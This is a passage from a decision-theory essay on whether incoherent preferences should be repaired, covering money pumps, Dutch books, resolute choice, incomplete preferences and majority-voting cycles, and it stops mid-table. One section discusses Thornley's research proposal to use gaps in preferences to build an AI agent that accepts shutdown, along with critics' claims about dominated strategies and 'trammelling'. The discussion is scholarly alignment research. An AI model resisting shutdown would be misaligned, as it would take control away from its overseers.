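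If explosion holds for preferences, an agent that wants to reform gradually faces what this report calls the *identical-incoherence problem*. Suppose an agent has two prices for an apple and cyclic preferences about pizza, and it replaces the cycle with a ranking. Everything was implicitly worth the same to the agent before this repair, and everything still is, because the agent still has two prices for an apple. In the same way, a set of beliefs with one contradiction implies exactly as much as a set with fifty. No repair counts as progress until the agent removes its last inconsistency, which an agent with a normal number of options will probably never find. Anyone who wants to count a partial repair as progress needs another measure of incoherence, such as how much money a trader can extract from the agent.

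This is awkward for Grace too. She asks why an incoherent agent should become more coherent and not less, but if all incoherent agents are equally incoherent, such an agent can't become less coherent. The only possible change in its coherence would be to become fully coherent, and its values would count neither for nor against that.

In her essay on goal-directed behaviour, Grace seems to reason as though explosion did not hold. She imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls. She guesses that, after becoming coherent, it is more likely to value a red ball at exactly twelve blue balls than to want to ride a dolphin. Yet if the creature is also willing to sell at those prices, it will sell a red ball for ten blue balls and buy it back for fifteen. Five blue balls are then worth nothing to it, and so, by the apple argument, is everything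 it would trade for blue balls. By this reasoning, a price of twelve is no closer to its old preferences than wanting to ride a dolphin is. Her guess is still very plausible. It suggests that the creature's original preferences contain information about which repairs would suit it, and that chaining them all together loses this information.

### Sure losses and sure gains

An older argument about beliefs, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, has a similar symmetry. In *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Alan Hájek surveys its many versions. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The argument assumes that if an agent has credence p in a statement, it values a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise at p dollars, and will buy or sell the bet at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own odds, that together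 guarantee the agent a loss. According to the Dutch book theorem, someone can make a Dutch book against any agent whose credences break the laws of probability.

This theorem alone doesn't give anyone a reason to obey those laws. As Hájek remarks, the fact that everyone who breaks a rule will eventually die is no reason to keep it, since everyone who keeps it will die too. The argument also needs the converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, that nobody can make a Dutch book against credences that obey the laws.

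An agent might have credence 0.4 in X and 0.4 in not-X, although the laws of probability require the two to add up to 1. It then values two bets at 40 cents each, one that pays $1 if X is true and one that pays $1 if X is false. Exactly one of these bets must win. If the agent sells both at those prices, it collects 80 cents and pays out $1, so it is certain to lose 20 cents. If it buys both at those prices, it pays 80 cents and collects $1, so it is certain to gain 20 cents.

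Swapping buyer and seller turns any Dutch book into a sure gain, so if an agent's credences break the laws of probability, some set of bets at its own odds guarantees it a profit. No such set exists for an agent whose credences obey those laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* reports that Hájek uses this result to construct a parallel "Czech Book Argument", which concludes that people ought to violate the laws of probability. The two arguments appear to cancel out. In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, Hájek finds a strikingly similar structure in four important arguments for obeying the laws of probability, including the Dutch book argument and the one from representation theorems, which derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences.

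A natural reply is that bookmakers don't try to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that when both sides are trying to win, an incoherent agent can make a sure gain only if its opponent blunders. But the case for coherence then depends on whom the agent expects to bet against, and on whether it has to bet at all. Hájek compares the mere possibility of a loss to the possibility of dying painfully in Venice, which is hardly a reason to avoid the city even though only people who go there run that risk.

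Hájek himself breaks the symmetry by changing which bets count. The original theorems deal only with bets at exactly the agent's own odds, which the agent considers fair. A sensible agent will also accept better odds, which it considers favourable, so Hájek counts every bet that is fair or favourable. The table compares the agent above with one whose credences in X and not-X are both 0.5.

| Offer | Credences of 0.4 and 0.4 | Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 |
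|---|---|---|
| Sell both bets at 40 cents each | accepts, since each is fair, and loses 20 cents | refuses, since each bet is worth 50 cents |
| Buy both bets at 40 cents each | accepts, since each is fair, and gains 20 cents | accepts, since each is favourable, and gains 20 cents |

The coherent agent makes the sure gain and avoids the sure loss. Its protection against sure loss is general. If an agent's credences obey the laws of probability, any bet it considers fair or favourable has an expected value of zero or more by those credences, and so does any finite collection of such bets. A collection that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value, so the agent will never hold one. But coherence doesn't in general prevent an agent from making sure gains, as the bottom row of the table shows. The Czech argument fails because an agent doesn't need to be incoherent to make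 a sure gain.

Similarly, an agent that values an apple at $1.50 will buy at $1 and sell at $2, making a dollar, but will refuse to sell at $1 and buy back at $2, which would lose a dollar. It benefits from other people's mistakes without making the reverse mistake itself.

### Whether the repair answers Grace

Hájek's repair works because the agent with inconsistent credences wants money. Its inconsistency is in its beliefs about X and doesn't affect how much it values 20 cents, so it can see from the table that the other agent does better. Yudkowsky's hospital administrator could likewise check every purchase against the number of lives saved.

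If explosion holds, the agent with two prices for an apple has no such standard, because the fault is in its values. It regards a dollar gained and a dollar lost as equally good. Since it doesn't mind which it gets, avoiding sure losses while keeping sure gains is no advantage to it, and the repair doesn't answer Grace's question.

The repair does more for the diner, who would rather have $10 than $9 if offered the choice outright. Judged by that preference, any ranking of the toppings is better than circular preferences, because a diner with a ranking can still accept every gift of money and will never pay to go round in a circle. So it would be a mistake to say that circular preferences are as likely to make the diner rich as poor. Grace doesn't need to make that claim, because she can agree that a ranking is better for the diner's finances and still ask why one preference about money should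 outweigh three about pizza.

She treats the loss as equivalent to three swaps that the diner liked, and takes this to count in favour of the loss as much as the missing penny counts against it. A weak point in this argument is its assumption that the diner values the three swaps together at the sum of their separate values. Hájek calls the corresponding assumption about bets the package principle, and several philosophers reject it. For example, two bets might each pay too little to buy a bus ticket but together pay enough, which makes the pair worth more than the sum of the two bets' separate values.

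A package can also be worth less than its parts. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many numbered pieces. Eve can take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as she can. For each piece, she does better to take it than to leave it, but if she takes them all she must leave. Eve's preferences are not circular, and she can sensibly approve of each choice while being horrified by the result of making them all.

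Eve's case depends on an infinite set, so it does not settle the diner's, which involves only three swaps. But if the diner also rejects the package principle, they can like each swap and dislike the whole trip, and the three improvements give them no reason to welcome the loss. The diner may then no longer have any incoherence to repair. Hájek notes that people who reject the package principle for bets see no double-think in taking bets singly that they would refuse together, and the diner could take the same view of the swaps.

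### Grace's own doubts

Grace presented her argument as a puzzle. She wrote that she had mostly not read the coherence arguments, and asked whether she had misunderstood them. She also mentioned two observations about people that don't fit her argument well. Slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, just as slightly inconsistent people don't think they believe everything. And her impression is that people become more coherent over time, whereas her argument implies no particular direction of change.

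People with incoherent preferences don't feel the indifference that explosion implies, which is good evidence against it as an account of human psychology. A shopper who has valued an apple at $1 in one shop and $2 in another would be baffled to hear that they therefore don't mind losing their house. Grace could answer that the shopper hasn't noticed what their preferences imply. But if the implication never affects anything the shopper does or feels, it's hard to see why it should affect what they have reason to do.

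The evidence that people grow more coherent is weaker, since it is only an impression. Grace observes elsewhere that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and that we are "insistently incoherent" about the Allais paradox, the preference for certainty that Yudkowsky exploits with his two-setting switch.

If her impression is right, though, chance is a very poor explanation. A diner who strictly prefers one topping in every pair can have eight patterns of preference over three toppings: six rankings and two circles. With ten toppings there are 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, only about one in ten million of which is a ranking. People who revised their preferences at random would nearly always have a circle, and anyone who began with a ranking would soon lose it.

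So if people do become more coherent, something pushes them that way. It might be a reason they recognise, or it might equally be ridicule from their friends or the habit of copying people who seem to do well. Neither ridicule nor copying requires anyone to be persuaded that a lost penny outweighs three better slices of pizza. Grace asked for an account of the practical considerations that move human behaviour in one direction, because without one it is unclear whether the argument for coherence would apply to AI systems with minds very unlike ours.

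## The view that losses can be avoided without changing the preferences

Both views so far attribute the lost penny to the diner's preferences, but the trader collects it only because the diner also judges each offer separately and accepts any that looks good. A diner with the same preferences who chose differently might never pay, and would then have no loss to avoid by changing their preferences.

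Judging offers one at a time can also make an agent with coherent preferences lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes an endless series of offers, each of which adds to the agent's money. The agent can stop after any offer and keep its gains, but if it never stops, it has to return them all and pay a fee. An agent that prefers more money and judges each offer separately will accept every one and never stop. It needs to look ahead, and nobody would advise it to stop preferring more money instead.

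### Looking ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick suggested in 1986 that the victim of a money pump would foresee the loss and refuse to trade. Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple pump, although a diner who reasons backwards makes one trade before stopping. But foresight defeats it only because the trader goes away after a refusal. In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz designed a pump with a more persistent trader, which he and Gustafsson simplified in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020).

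In the pizza example, the diner starts with a mushroom slice and knows that the trader will make exactly three offers. The diner can trade mushroom for pineapple, pineapple for onion, and onion plus a penny for mushroom. If the diner refuses an offer, the next offer is the same. The table works backwards from the third offer, and each row assumes that the diner will make the later choices shown in the rows above it.

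| Offer | Slice in hand | Final result if the diner accepts | Final result if the diner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | onion | mushroom less a penny | onion |
| Third | pineapple | onion | pineapple |
| Third | mushroom | pineapple | mushroom |
| Second | pineapple | mushroom less a penny | onion |
| Second | mushroom | onion | pineapple |
| First | mushroom | mushroom less a penny | onion |

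In every row the diner prefers the result of accepting, so they accept all three offers and finish with a mushroom slice and one penny less, as they foresaw. If they had refused the first offer, they would have accepted the next two and finished with onion instead of mushroom.

The weak point is the fifth row. A diner who reaches it has already refused the first offer, which by this reasoning was a mistake. Someone who has just made a mistake may not trust themselves to choose well afterwards. Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the pump from working. Suppose the diner expects that, if they accept the first offer, they will blunder and keep the pineapple to the end. Accepting then leads to pineapple and refusing leads to onion, so they refuse. Accepting would therefore be a mistake, so the diner expects to blunder only after making a mistake, which is not unreasonable.

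Gustafsson and Rabinowicz built the Upfront Money Pump to avoid this problem. The diner gets up to three offers, in this order: pay a penny to keep the mushroom slice, swap it for onion, or swap it for pineapple. The offers end once the diner accepts one. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz need to assume only that a diner who has made no mistakes so far will keep choosing rationally and expects to.

1. Suppose a diner could reach the third offer without a mistake. They would take pineapple there. But then, in refusing onion at the second offer, they gave up onion for pineapple, which they like less. That was a mistake, so no diner reaches the third offer without one.
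2. Suppose a diner could reach the second offer without a mistake. By step 1 they would take the onion. But then, in refusing the first offer, they gave up mushroom less a penny for onion, which they like less. That was a mistake too.

So refusing the first offer is irrational, and the diner pays. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz claim only this, and leave open whether being exploitable shows that circular preferences are irrational. Gustafsson argues in a later book that it does.

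### Pumps that don't need backward reasoning

Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes another way to exploit an agent with foresight. Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She owns one pint of each. A seller will offer her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate, regardless of which earlier offers she accepted. The table shows what she ends up with, depending on whether she accepts the first deal and the two later ones.

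| Later deals she accepts | If she accepts the first deal | If she refuses the first deal |
|---|---|---|
| both | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 chocolate |
| second only | 1 strawberry, 2 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 2 chocolate |
| third only | 1 vanilla, 2 strawberry, less money | 2 vanilla, 1 strawberry |
| neither | 2 strawberry, 1 chocolate, less money | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry, 1 chocolate |

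In every row, accepting the first deal gives Jones one more pint of strawberry and one fewer of vanilla for a little money. She likes that exchange, so she accepts without having to predict what she will do next. The same comparison favours accepting the second and third deals. She finishes in the top left cell, with the three pints she began with and less money, when she could have finished in the bottom right.

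The deluxe pump works on fewer people than the Upfront Money Pump. Dougherty has to assume that Jones's tastes stay the same however much ice cream she owns. Someone whose preferences stop being circular once she has two pints is safe, and so is someone with circular preferences among jobs, if she can hold only one. He also assumes that Jones's choices don't influence one another. If accepting the first deal would cause her to accept the rest, and refusing it would cause her to refuse the rest, then she is choosing between the top left and bottom right cells, and she should refuse.

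In a 2013 article, Gustafsson had also tried to do without a sequence of offers by giving the agent all three options at once. Whichever one the agent takes, it prefers another, so no choice will satisfy it. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that preferences between pairs needn't settle what an agent prefers when it has three options. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then look cowardly. Given all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome, since preferring Rome to the mountains looks cultured.

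Staying at home means something different to Maurice depending on what he turns down, but Levy argues that the point holds even without this feature. An agent that treats an option as the same whichever single alternative it rejects may still see that option differently in a choice among three, and it can also pick at random. This is a good objection to the 2013 argument, but it doesn't affect Dougherty's pump, where Jones only ever accepts or refuses one deal.

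It also doesn't affect a scheme by John Cantwell, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss. The diner first picks one of three pairs: mushroom for a penny or onion for free, onion for a penny or pineapple for free, and pineapple for a penny or mushroom for free. In each pair the diner prefers the first item, so whichever pair they pick, they pay a penny for a topping that another pair offered free. But the trader can't count on a profit, because a diner who arrives with mushroom may leave with pineapple and a penny poorer, which they prefer to keeping the mushroom.

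### Sticking to a plan

A diner facing the Upfront Money Pump could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and then do so, keeping both the slice and the penny. Philosophers call this resolute choice. It conflicts with the assumption, which *Money-Pump Arguments* calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether an option is rational at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. At the third offer the diner can reach only pineapple and mushroom. If separability holds, the earlier plan has no bearing on that choice and the diner takes the pineapple.

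Gustafsson defends separability by asking how the diner would actually manage to turn down the pineapple.

They might turn down the pineapple while still wanting it. He thinks this is irrational, because the description of each outcome includes everything the diner cares about. The plan was meant to save the penny, but at the third offer the penny is safe either way, so refusing the pineapple no longer achieves anything.

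They might stop wanting it once they had made the plan. But a diner who has to adopt new preferences to escape the pump has done what the critics of circular preferences recommended, so Gustafsson counts the escape as a victory for money-pump arguments.

The diner might make themselves unable to accept the offer, just as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. Gustafsson answers that this adds an option that wasn't in the original puzzle, and that it would be a bad choice if its price were high enough.

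Or they might simply care about keeping to plans. Gustafsson asks why anyone would, once the reasons for making the plan have lapsed.

These replies are strong if the question is whether circular preferences are rational, but weaker if it is whether the diner has a reason to get rid of them. The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes a rule, self-regulation, that requires an agent to avoid, if it can, any option that might lead through permissible choices to a result it would have rejected in a single choice among all the available plans. A diner with circular tastes can reject mushroom less a penny without ranking the three toppings, because mushroom is better and also beats everything that mushroom less a penny beats. The rule therefore requires them to refuse the first offer.

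Gustafsson thinks his proof about the Upfront Money Pump shows that this refusal is irrational. Ahmed replies that agents who follow his rule don't get exploited, even if the refusal is irrational. Gustafsson is right that this is irrelevant to whether rationality forbids circular preferences, but it is highly relevant to a diner who only wants to avoid losing the penny.

Separability can also make agents with coherent preferences worse off. In a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. A traveller who considers only what is still ahead won't pay on arrival. The driver foresees this and leaves the traveller in the desert.

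A plan also preserves more of the diner's tastes than repair does. The planner can still choose mushroom over onion when a restaurant serves only those two, and acts against a preference only when someone has arranged the toppings in a loop. But they have to notice the loop and remember the plan. They also need a reason to plan, which is the wish to keep the penny. A diner who considers a penny a fair price for three improvements has no more reason to plan than to repair, so Grace's question applies to plans as well.

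### Gaps in place of circles

The planner with circular preferences sometimes has to refuse a slice they want. An agent with incomplete preferences may be able to avoid losses without ever doing this.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made this case in 2023. He was arguing against a common claim in writing on AI, which is that theorems prove any agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. He reviewed the theorems usually cited for this claim and found that none of them has that conclusion.

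- The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and similar ones by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey, connect axioms about preferences with a utility function. They don't mention loss.
- The Dutch book theorems and Cox's theorem constrain an agent's beliefs and leave its preferences alone.
- The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies. It states that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But it assumes from the start that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

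Rohin Shah answered with a short theorem. Let P(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from x to y. Suppose P(x, y) and P(y, z) are above zero and P(z, x) is at least zero. A trader can then make money by moving the agent from x to y to z and back to x. So if nobody can money-pump the agent, P(z, x) must be negative. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cyclic preferences. It can't show that agents will fill the gaps in their preferences, because it assumes that the agent has a price for every move, as Shah acknowledges.

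Some of the disagreement is about words. Critics objected that the theorems on Thornley's list plainly deserve the name "coherence theorems", and Shah thought it unfair to fault an informal summary for leaving out an assumption. But the omission matters, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser.

The simplest money pump for gaps doesn't force the agent to lose money. Suppose an agent owns a Fabergé egg and has a gap between the egg and a long-lost wedding album. The gap is wide enough that adding or subtracting a dollar on either side doesn't create a preference. A trader offers to swap the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg less a dollar. The agent has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and lose a dollar, but it is also free to refuse either one.

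Under Thornley's rule, such an agent never chooses an option that it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. Once it has traded the egg for the album, it won't trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. Keeping the album doesn't go against its preferences, since it doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley also argues that the rule never requires an agent to act against a preference, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose the agent turns down A in order to choose later between B and C. It would do this only if at least one of them was not worse than A. The rule could make the agent act against a preference only if it forbade B for being worse than A, and C was worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, by transitivity, and the agent would have had no reason to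 turn A down.

The diner with circular preferences can't rely on this proof, which assumes transitive preferences. If they follow the rule in the Upfront Money Pump, they keep their penny. They refuse the first offer, then refuse onion because it is worse than mushroom less a penny, then refuse pineapple because it is worse than onion. But they are left with mushroom, which they like less than the pineapple they refused. Against the persistent trader, the rule can leave them with no permissible option. If they have swapped mushroom for pineapple and then declined onion, they may not keep the pineapple, because it is worse than the onion they declined, and they may not take the onion, because it is worse than the mushroom they gave up.

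### Missing a free dollar

An agent can also end up with a dominated strategy by refusing too many trades. John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, once described an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy, and saw nothing wrong with it. He withdraws that view in *Why Not Subagents?* and holds that incomplete preferences imply a dominated strategy.

Refusing a trade can leave an agent worse off. Suppose the trader offers the album for the egg, and then the egg plus a dollar for the album. An agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers will refuse the album and keep the egg, when it could have had the egg plus a dollar. Thornley's rule doesn't prevent this on its own, because it depends only on what the agent has already turned down. The agent might keep the egg at the first step because it expects it would otherwise end up with the album.

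Planning over the whole sequence prevents the loss. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it faces a finite set of possible outcomes, with no element of chance, then there is at least one outcome to which it prefers none of the others. If it plans to reach such an outcome, it can't end up with a dominated result. It will also never want to abandon the plan, because every outcome it can still reach later is one it considered at the start. In the egg case, this rules out keeping the egg, which is worse than the egg plus a dollar. If the agent's preferences instead form a circle, such an outcome need not exist, because for each option in the circle there is another the agent prefers.

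Sami Petersen develops a formal version of this position in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, with theorems about agents with gaps in their preferences. Petersen is interested in such gaps because Thornley has proposed using them to design an AI agent that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button. Wentworth and David Lorell argued that the gaps would make the agent play strictly dominated strategies, and Petersen claims this is false.

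Gustafsson again uses separability in his reply about agents with gaps. Once the agent has swapped the egg for the album, the egg is out of reach, so it can't be irrational to take the egg less a dollar. Yet the two swaps together are irrational. He concludes that the first swap was the mistake, and uses this to construct a pump that does force an agent with gaps to pay. He also argues that an agent does nothing irrational if it drops a plan that it no longer prefers to the alternative. He may be right, but it does nothing irrational by keeping to the plan either, so an agent that dislikes losing dollars can keep to it.

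A more worrying reply is that an agent that follows such a rule will eventually behave as if it had no gaps in its preferences. Once it has chosen the album over the egg, it has to treat the album as better than the egg minus a dollar, and each further choice settles more comparisons. Writers on the shutdown problem call this *trammelling*. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* complains that Petersen's proposal "just frontloads all the trammelling", so that it happens at the first step. Thornley accepts that a wide enough variety of past choices would make the agent act as if its preferences were complete, but thinks this might take a very long time or never happen. The agent in the example can still lack a preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. If trammelling does settle every comparison, the agent will behave as it would have if its preferences had been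 repaired, even though they haven't changed.

Both rules work best when the agent knows what offers are coming. If it takes the album expecting a later chance at the egg plus a dollar, and the trader then offers only the egg less a dollar, it can't get back to where it was. Thornley replies that complete preferences don't protect an agent against bad information either. But he has since become less confident that advanced AI agents will know their offers in advance.

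The rule also needs an amendment to handle chance. An agent might turn down a safe option for a lottery it prefers, then get a bad result. Under the original rule, it couldn't then accept a slightly worse version of the safe option, even if that version was far better than the lottery's result. Thornley therefore limits the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing new since it turned the option down.

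### Caring about more than the slice

So far the diner has cared only about the topping and the money. Thornley gives the example of an agent that pays to go from vanilla to strawberry, from strawberry to chocolate and from chocolate back to vanilla. The agent has wasted its money and has a reason to change if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades and this sequence is its favourite. An observer who sees only the trades can't tell which it cares about.

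Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function makes this fully general. A diner who can accept or refuse each of three offers has eight possible histories. A utility function can assign 1 to the history in which the diner accepts every offer and 0 to the other seven. The diner who is money-pumped by accepting all three then gets the highest possible utility. If the diner had refused every offer, a different function could assign the 1 to that history instead.

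If we could describe outcomes as finely as we liked, no behaviour would violate the requirement to have coherent preferences. Gustafsson therefore proposes that we count two outcomes as different only if rationality doesn't require the agent to be indifferent between them. This lets Maurice distinguish a cowardly evening at home from a restful one, but it doesn't let the diner distinguish "mushroom less a penny" from "mushroom less a penny when I could have kept the penny". Gustafsson thinks the missed chance is a sunk cost, and that caring about it for its own sake is irrational. He admits that this departs from a purely formal theory of rationality, since it restricts what an agent may care about. A diner who simply hates being money-pumped can reply that they do care about the missed chance, and that this stops them losing the penny whether or not Gustafsson counts it as rational.

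Grace's reply to Shah, that coherence depends on the preferences behind the behaviour, doesn't restrict what an agent may care about. A utility function that an observer makes up afterwards doesn't show that the agent was coherent. We can sometimes find out more by offering a different choice, such as letting the diner either make the three swaps and pay a penny, or skip them and keep both the mushroom slice and the penny. Someone who enjoys trading will choose the swaps, and someone who cares only about toppings and money will not. Shah could write a new utility function to fit either choice, but only after seeing it, whereas Grace's account lets us predict the choice from what the diner wanted beforehand.

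### Whether the circle is still there

These ways of avoiding loss differ in how much pressure they leave on an agent to change its preferences. A diner who values the trading loses nothing, so there is no pressure. An agent with gaps in its preferences needs a sensible rule for choosing, but where the proofs apply, the rule never conflicts with what the agent wants. The threat of loss is therefore a reason for such an agent to choose carefully, but not a reason to fill the gaps. A planner with circular preferences still faces some pressure, because whenever a trader makes the offer that would complete the circle, the planner has to act against their own taste in pizza to avoid the loss.

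Suppose this planner adopts a permanent rule never to complete a cycle of choices. On Monday they choose pineapple over mushroom, and on Tuesday onion over pineapple. On Wednesday the restaurant has only mushroom and onion. They prefer mushroom, but the rule requires them to take onion. From then on all their choices fit the ranking onion, pineapple, mushroom, and an observer couldn't distinguish them from a diner who had made their preferences coherent. Gustafsson cites a finding that people don't let themselves be money-pumped continuously, and suggests that those who revise their preferences have learned the lesson of the money pump. But the behaviour alone doesn't show whether people have revised their preferences or only learned when to stop acting on them.

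Whether the lifelong planner still has circular preferences depends on what a preference is. If it is only a pattern in what someone chooses, the planner's preferences were no longer circular by Wednesday. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank options in one's mind when comparing them, and in that sense the planner still has all three. This matters because the planner eats the onion on Wednesday wishing it were mushroom, which the repaired diner doesn't. The ranking that the planner's choices follow also depends on which two toppings the restaurant happened to serve on Monday and Tuesday. If the planner forgot those two meals, they would choose mushroom over onion the next time, and a trader could start collecting pennies from them again.

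## How far one inconsistency spreads through an agent's values

Grace's argument is strongest if one inconsistency makes everything an agent cares about implicitly equal in value. Grace herself wondered whether some creatures could confine their incoherence to part of their values. If they can, they can still judge the inconsistency by the rest of their values, and the lost penny may count against it.

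Her example, which relies on three assumptions, was an agent that valued an apple at both $1 and $2 and could therefore trade its way from any holding to any other.

- The agent chains its judgements without limit. Turning four apples into a million dollars took almost two million trades. An agent that stopped after ten trades could lose at most $5, because each lost dollar takes one sale at $1 and one purchase at $2.
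- Goods trade against a common currency in both directions. The loaf of bread became caught up in the inconsistency because the agent would both buy it and sell it for $2.
- Both prices apply at every level of wealth. An agent that became consistent when it was poor would stop losing money at that point.

### Sorting options into groups

To see what happens when these assumptions fail, we can draw each option as a dot, with an arrow from X to Y if an agent holding X would accept Y in exchange. Y is reachable from X if a chain of arrows leads there. Two options are in the same group if each is reachable from the other.

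No option can belong to two groups, because if A and B are reachable from each other, and so are B and C, then joining the chains makes A and C reachable from each other too. The groups also cannot form a circle. If trades led from one group to another and back, every option in each would be reachable from every option in the other, so the two would be a single group. However incoherent an agent is, its groups therefore have an order, although some groups may have no chain of trades between them. Explosion is the special case where there is only one group.

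Suppose a raffle winner can swap her prize for others but can't sell it or add money. She prefers a bicycle to a book, a book to any fruit, and any fruit to nothing. Among the fruits, she prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a bag of cherries, and the cherries to an apple.

| Prize she holds | What she can reach through swaps she accepts |
|---|---|
| nothing | any fruit, the book, the bicycle |
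| any fruit | the other two fruits, the book, the bicycle |
| the book | the bicycle |
| the bicycle | no other prize |

She may keep swapping one fruit for another, but she will never end up with nothing or give up the bicycle for a banana. Her six options form four groups, and only the fruits lack a consistent order.

An inconsistency does more damage when it connects options that are further apart in the agent's ranking. Suppose she ranks everything in the order bicycle, book, apple, banana, cherries, nothing, except that she would take the cherries over the bicycle. She can then go from the bicycle to the cherries and back up through the banana, the apple and the book to the bicycle, so five of the six options merge. If her only exception were to take the apple over the book, she would still have a consistent ranking, with those two swapped. In general, one reversed preference between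 options that aren't neighbours merges those two options and everything ranked between them.

Several small circles can also combine into a large one. If one circle contains the first, second and third options in a ranking, and another contains the third, fourth and fifth, then all five form one circle, because the third option belongs to both.

### A diner who never loses the last $50

Money tends to spread an inconsistency because people will exchange it for many things. The original diner could get from any level of wealth to any other, but only because they were willing to pay at every level.

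A more careful diner might pay 1 per cent of any wealth above $50 for each round. If this diner starts with W dollars, and W is more than 50, then after n rounds they have

50 + (W − 50) × 0.99ⁿ

A diner who starts with $150 has $149 after one round, $86.60 after a hundred and $50.66 after five hundred. The total keeps falling but never reaches $50.

All amounts above $50 therefore belong to one group. To get from $150 to $120, the diner goes round until they have less than $120, then accepts a gift that makes up the difference. To get back, they accept another $30. At $50 or below, the diner pays nothing, so gifts can make them richer but no trade they accept makes them poorer. Amounts such as $20, $30 and $50 keep their order, and all of them rank below the merged group. (If money comes in whole cents and the trader rounds each fee down, payments stop at $50.99.)

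The same limit protects the diner's other goods, as long as those goods trade at steady prices. The diner pays only when they have more than $50 in cash, and still has more than $50 afterwards, so their total worth can't fall to $50 either. Credit is more dangerous, because a diner with $150 who looked only at the cash in hand could borrow $1,000, pay almost $1,100 going round the toppings, and end up with a net debt of about $950.

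An agent could also have circular preferences and never pay for them, though Gustafsson assumes that no agent is like this. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump* describes an agent that will trade around a circle of three options for free as often as anyone likes, but won't pay even the smallest amount to make a trade. Its preferences about money are unaffected. According to the essay, a trader can't get around this by asking for an ever smaller chance of a dollar, because nobody can physically produce arbitrarily small probabilities. The essay acknowledges that the agent is almost indistinguishable from one that is indifferent among the three options, and concludes that an agent can violate the axioms only when it doesn't matter.

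### Trades that go only one way

Some people won't sell certain things at any price. Suppose a woman feels this way about her grandmother's ring, which she owns and would pay to get back if she lost it. She also has the original diner's circular tastes in toppings, and will keep paying to switch toppings until she runs out of money.

Every amount of money with the ring merges into one group, and every amount without it merges into a lower one. She will move from the lower group to the higher by buying the ring back, but she will never trade in the other direction. Her confusion about pizza can therefore lead her to trade away all her money, but not the ring.

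The protection works in only one direction. If she had circular preferences among three heirlooms and would pay to swap each for the next, refusing to sell them wouldn't protect her money. A trader could take it a little at a time while leaving her with an heirloom.

The refusal also has to be absolute. If she would sell the ring for a million dollars, a trader could buy it, win back the million through rounds of toppings, and leave her with neither. Or suppose she accepts a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of losing the ring. After a million such gambles, she has about a 63 per cent chance of having lost it, and she can lose the dollars to the trader as before. To keep the ring safe, she has to refuse every such gamble, however small the risk. But then she limits the effects of one violation of the axioms by committing another, because she violates continuity, just like the person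 who won't accept any risk of death for a second candy bar.

### Majority voting, where the inconsistency reaches everything

In voting theory, incoherence can spread widely even when no one is careless with money, although these examples may suggest otherwise. A group that decides by majority can have circular preferences even if each member's preferences are coherent, and these circles usually include every option the group could consider.

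*The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller 2014) sets out the standard model, in which each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per issue. In the simplest version, each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. If there is only one issue, such as how much to spend on schools, and an odd number of voters, the middle voter's ideal policy beats every other in a majority vote, and majority preferences don't form circles.

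With two or more issues, a policy beats all the others only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters' ideal points form pairs on exactly opposite sides of it. (The condition is slightly weaker if several voters share that ideal point.) Voters are almost never arranged this symmetrically. McKelvey (1976) proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* that when no policy is unbeaten, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

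*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extends the result from voters who measure distance in this simple way to voters with any continuous utility functions, provided that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Under these weaker assumptions, almost any two policies are linked.

Suppose three councillors are setting a budget for schools and roads, in millions of dollars. Ann wants 50 for each. Ben wants 110 for schools and 50 for roads, and Cara wants the reverse. The current budget is 70 for each. The table gives the distance of each proposal from each councillor's ideal budget.

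| Schools, roads | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who prefers it to the budget in the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70 | 28.3 | 44.7 | 44.7 | (current budget) |
| 89, 89 | 55.2 | 44.3 | 44.3 | Ben and Cara |
| 89, 12 | 54.5 | 43.4 | 105.5 | Ann and Ben |
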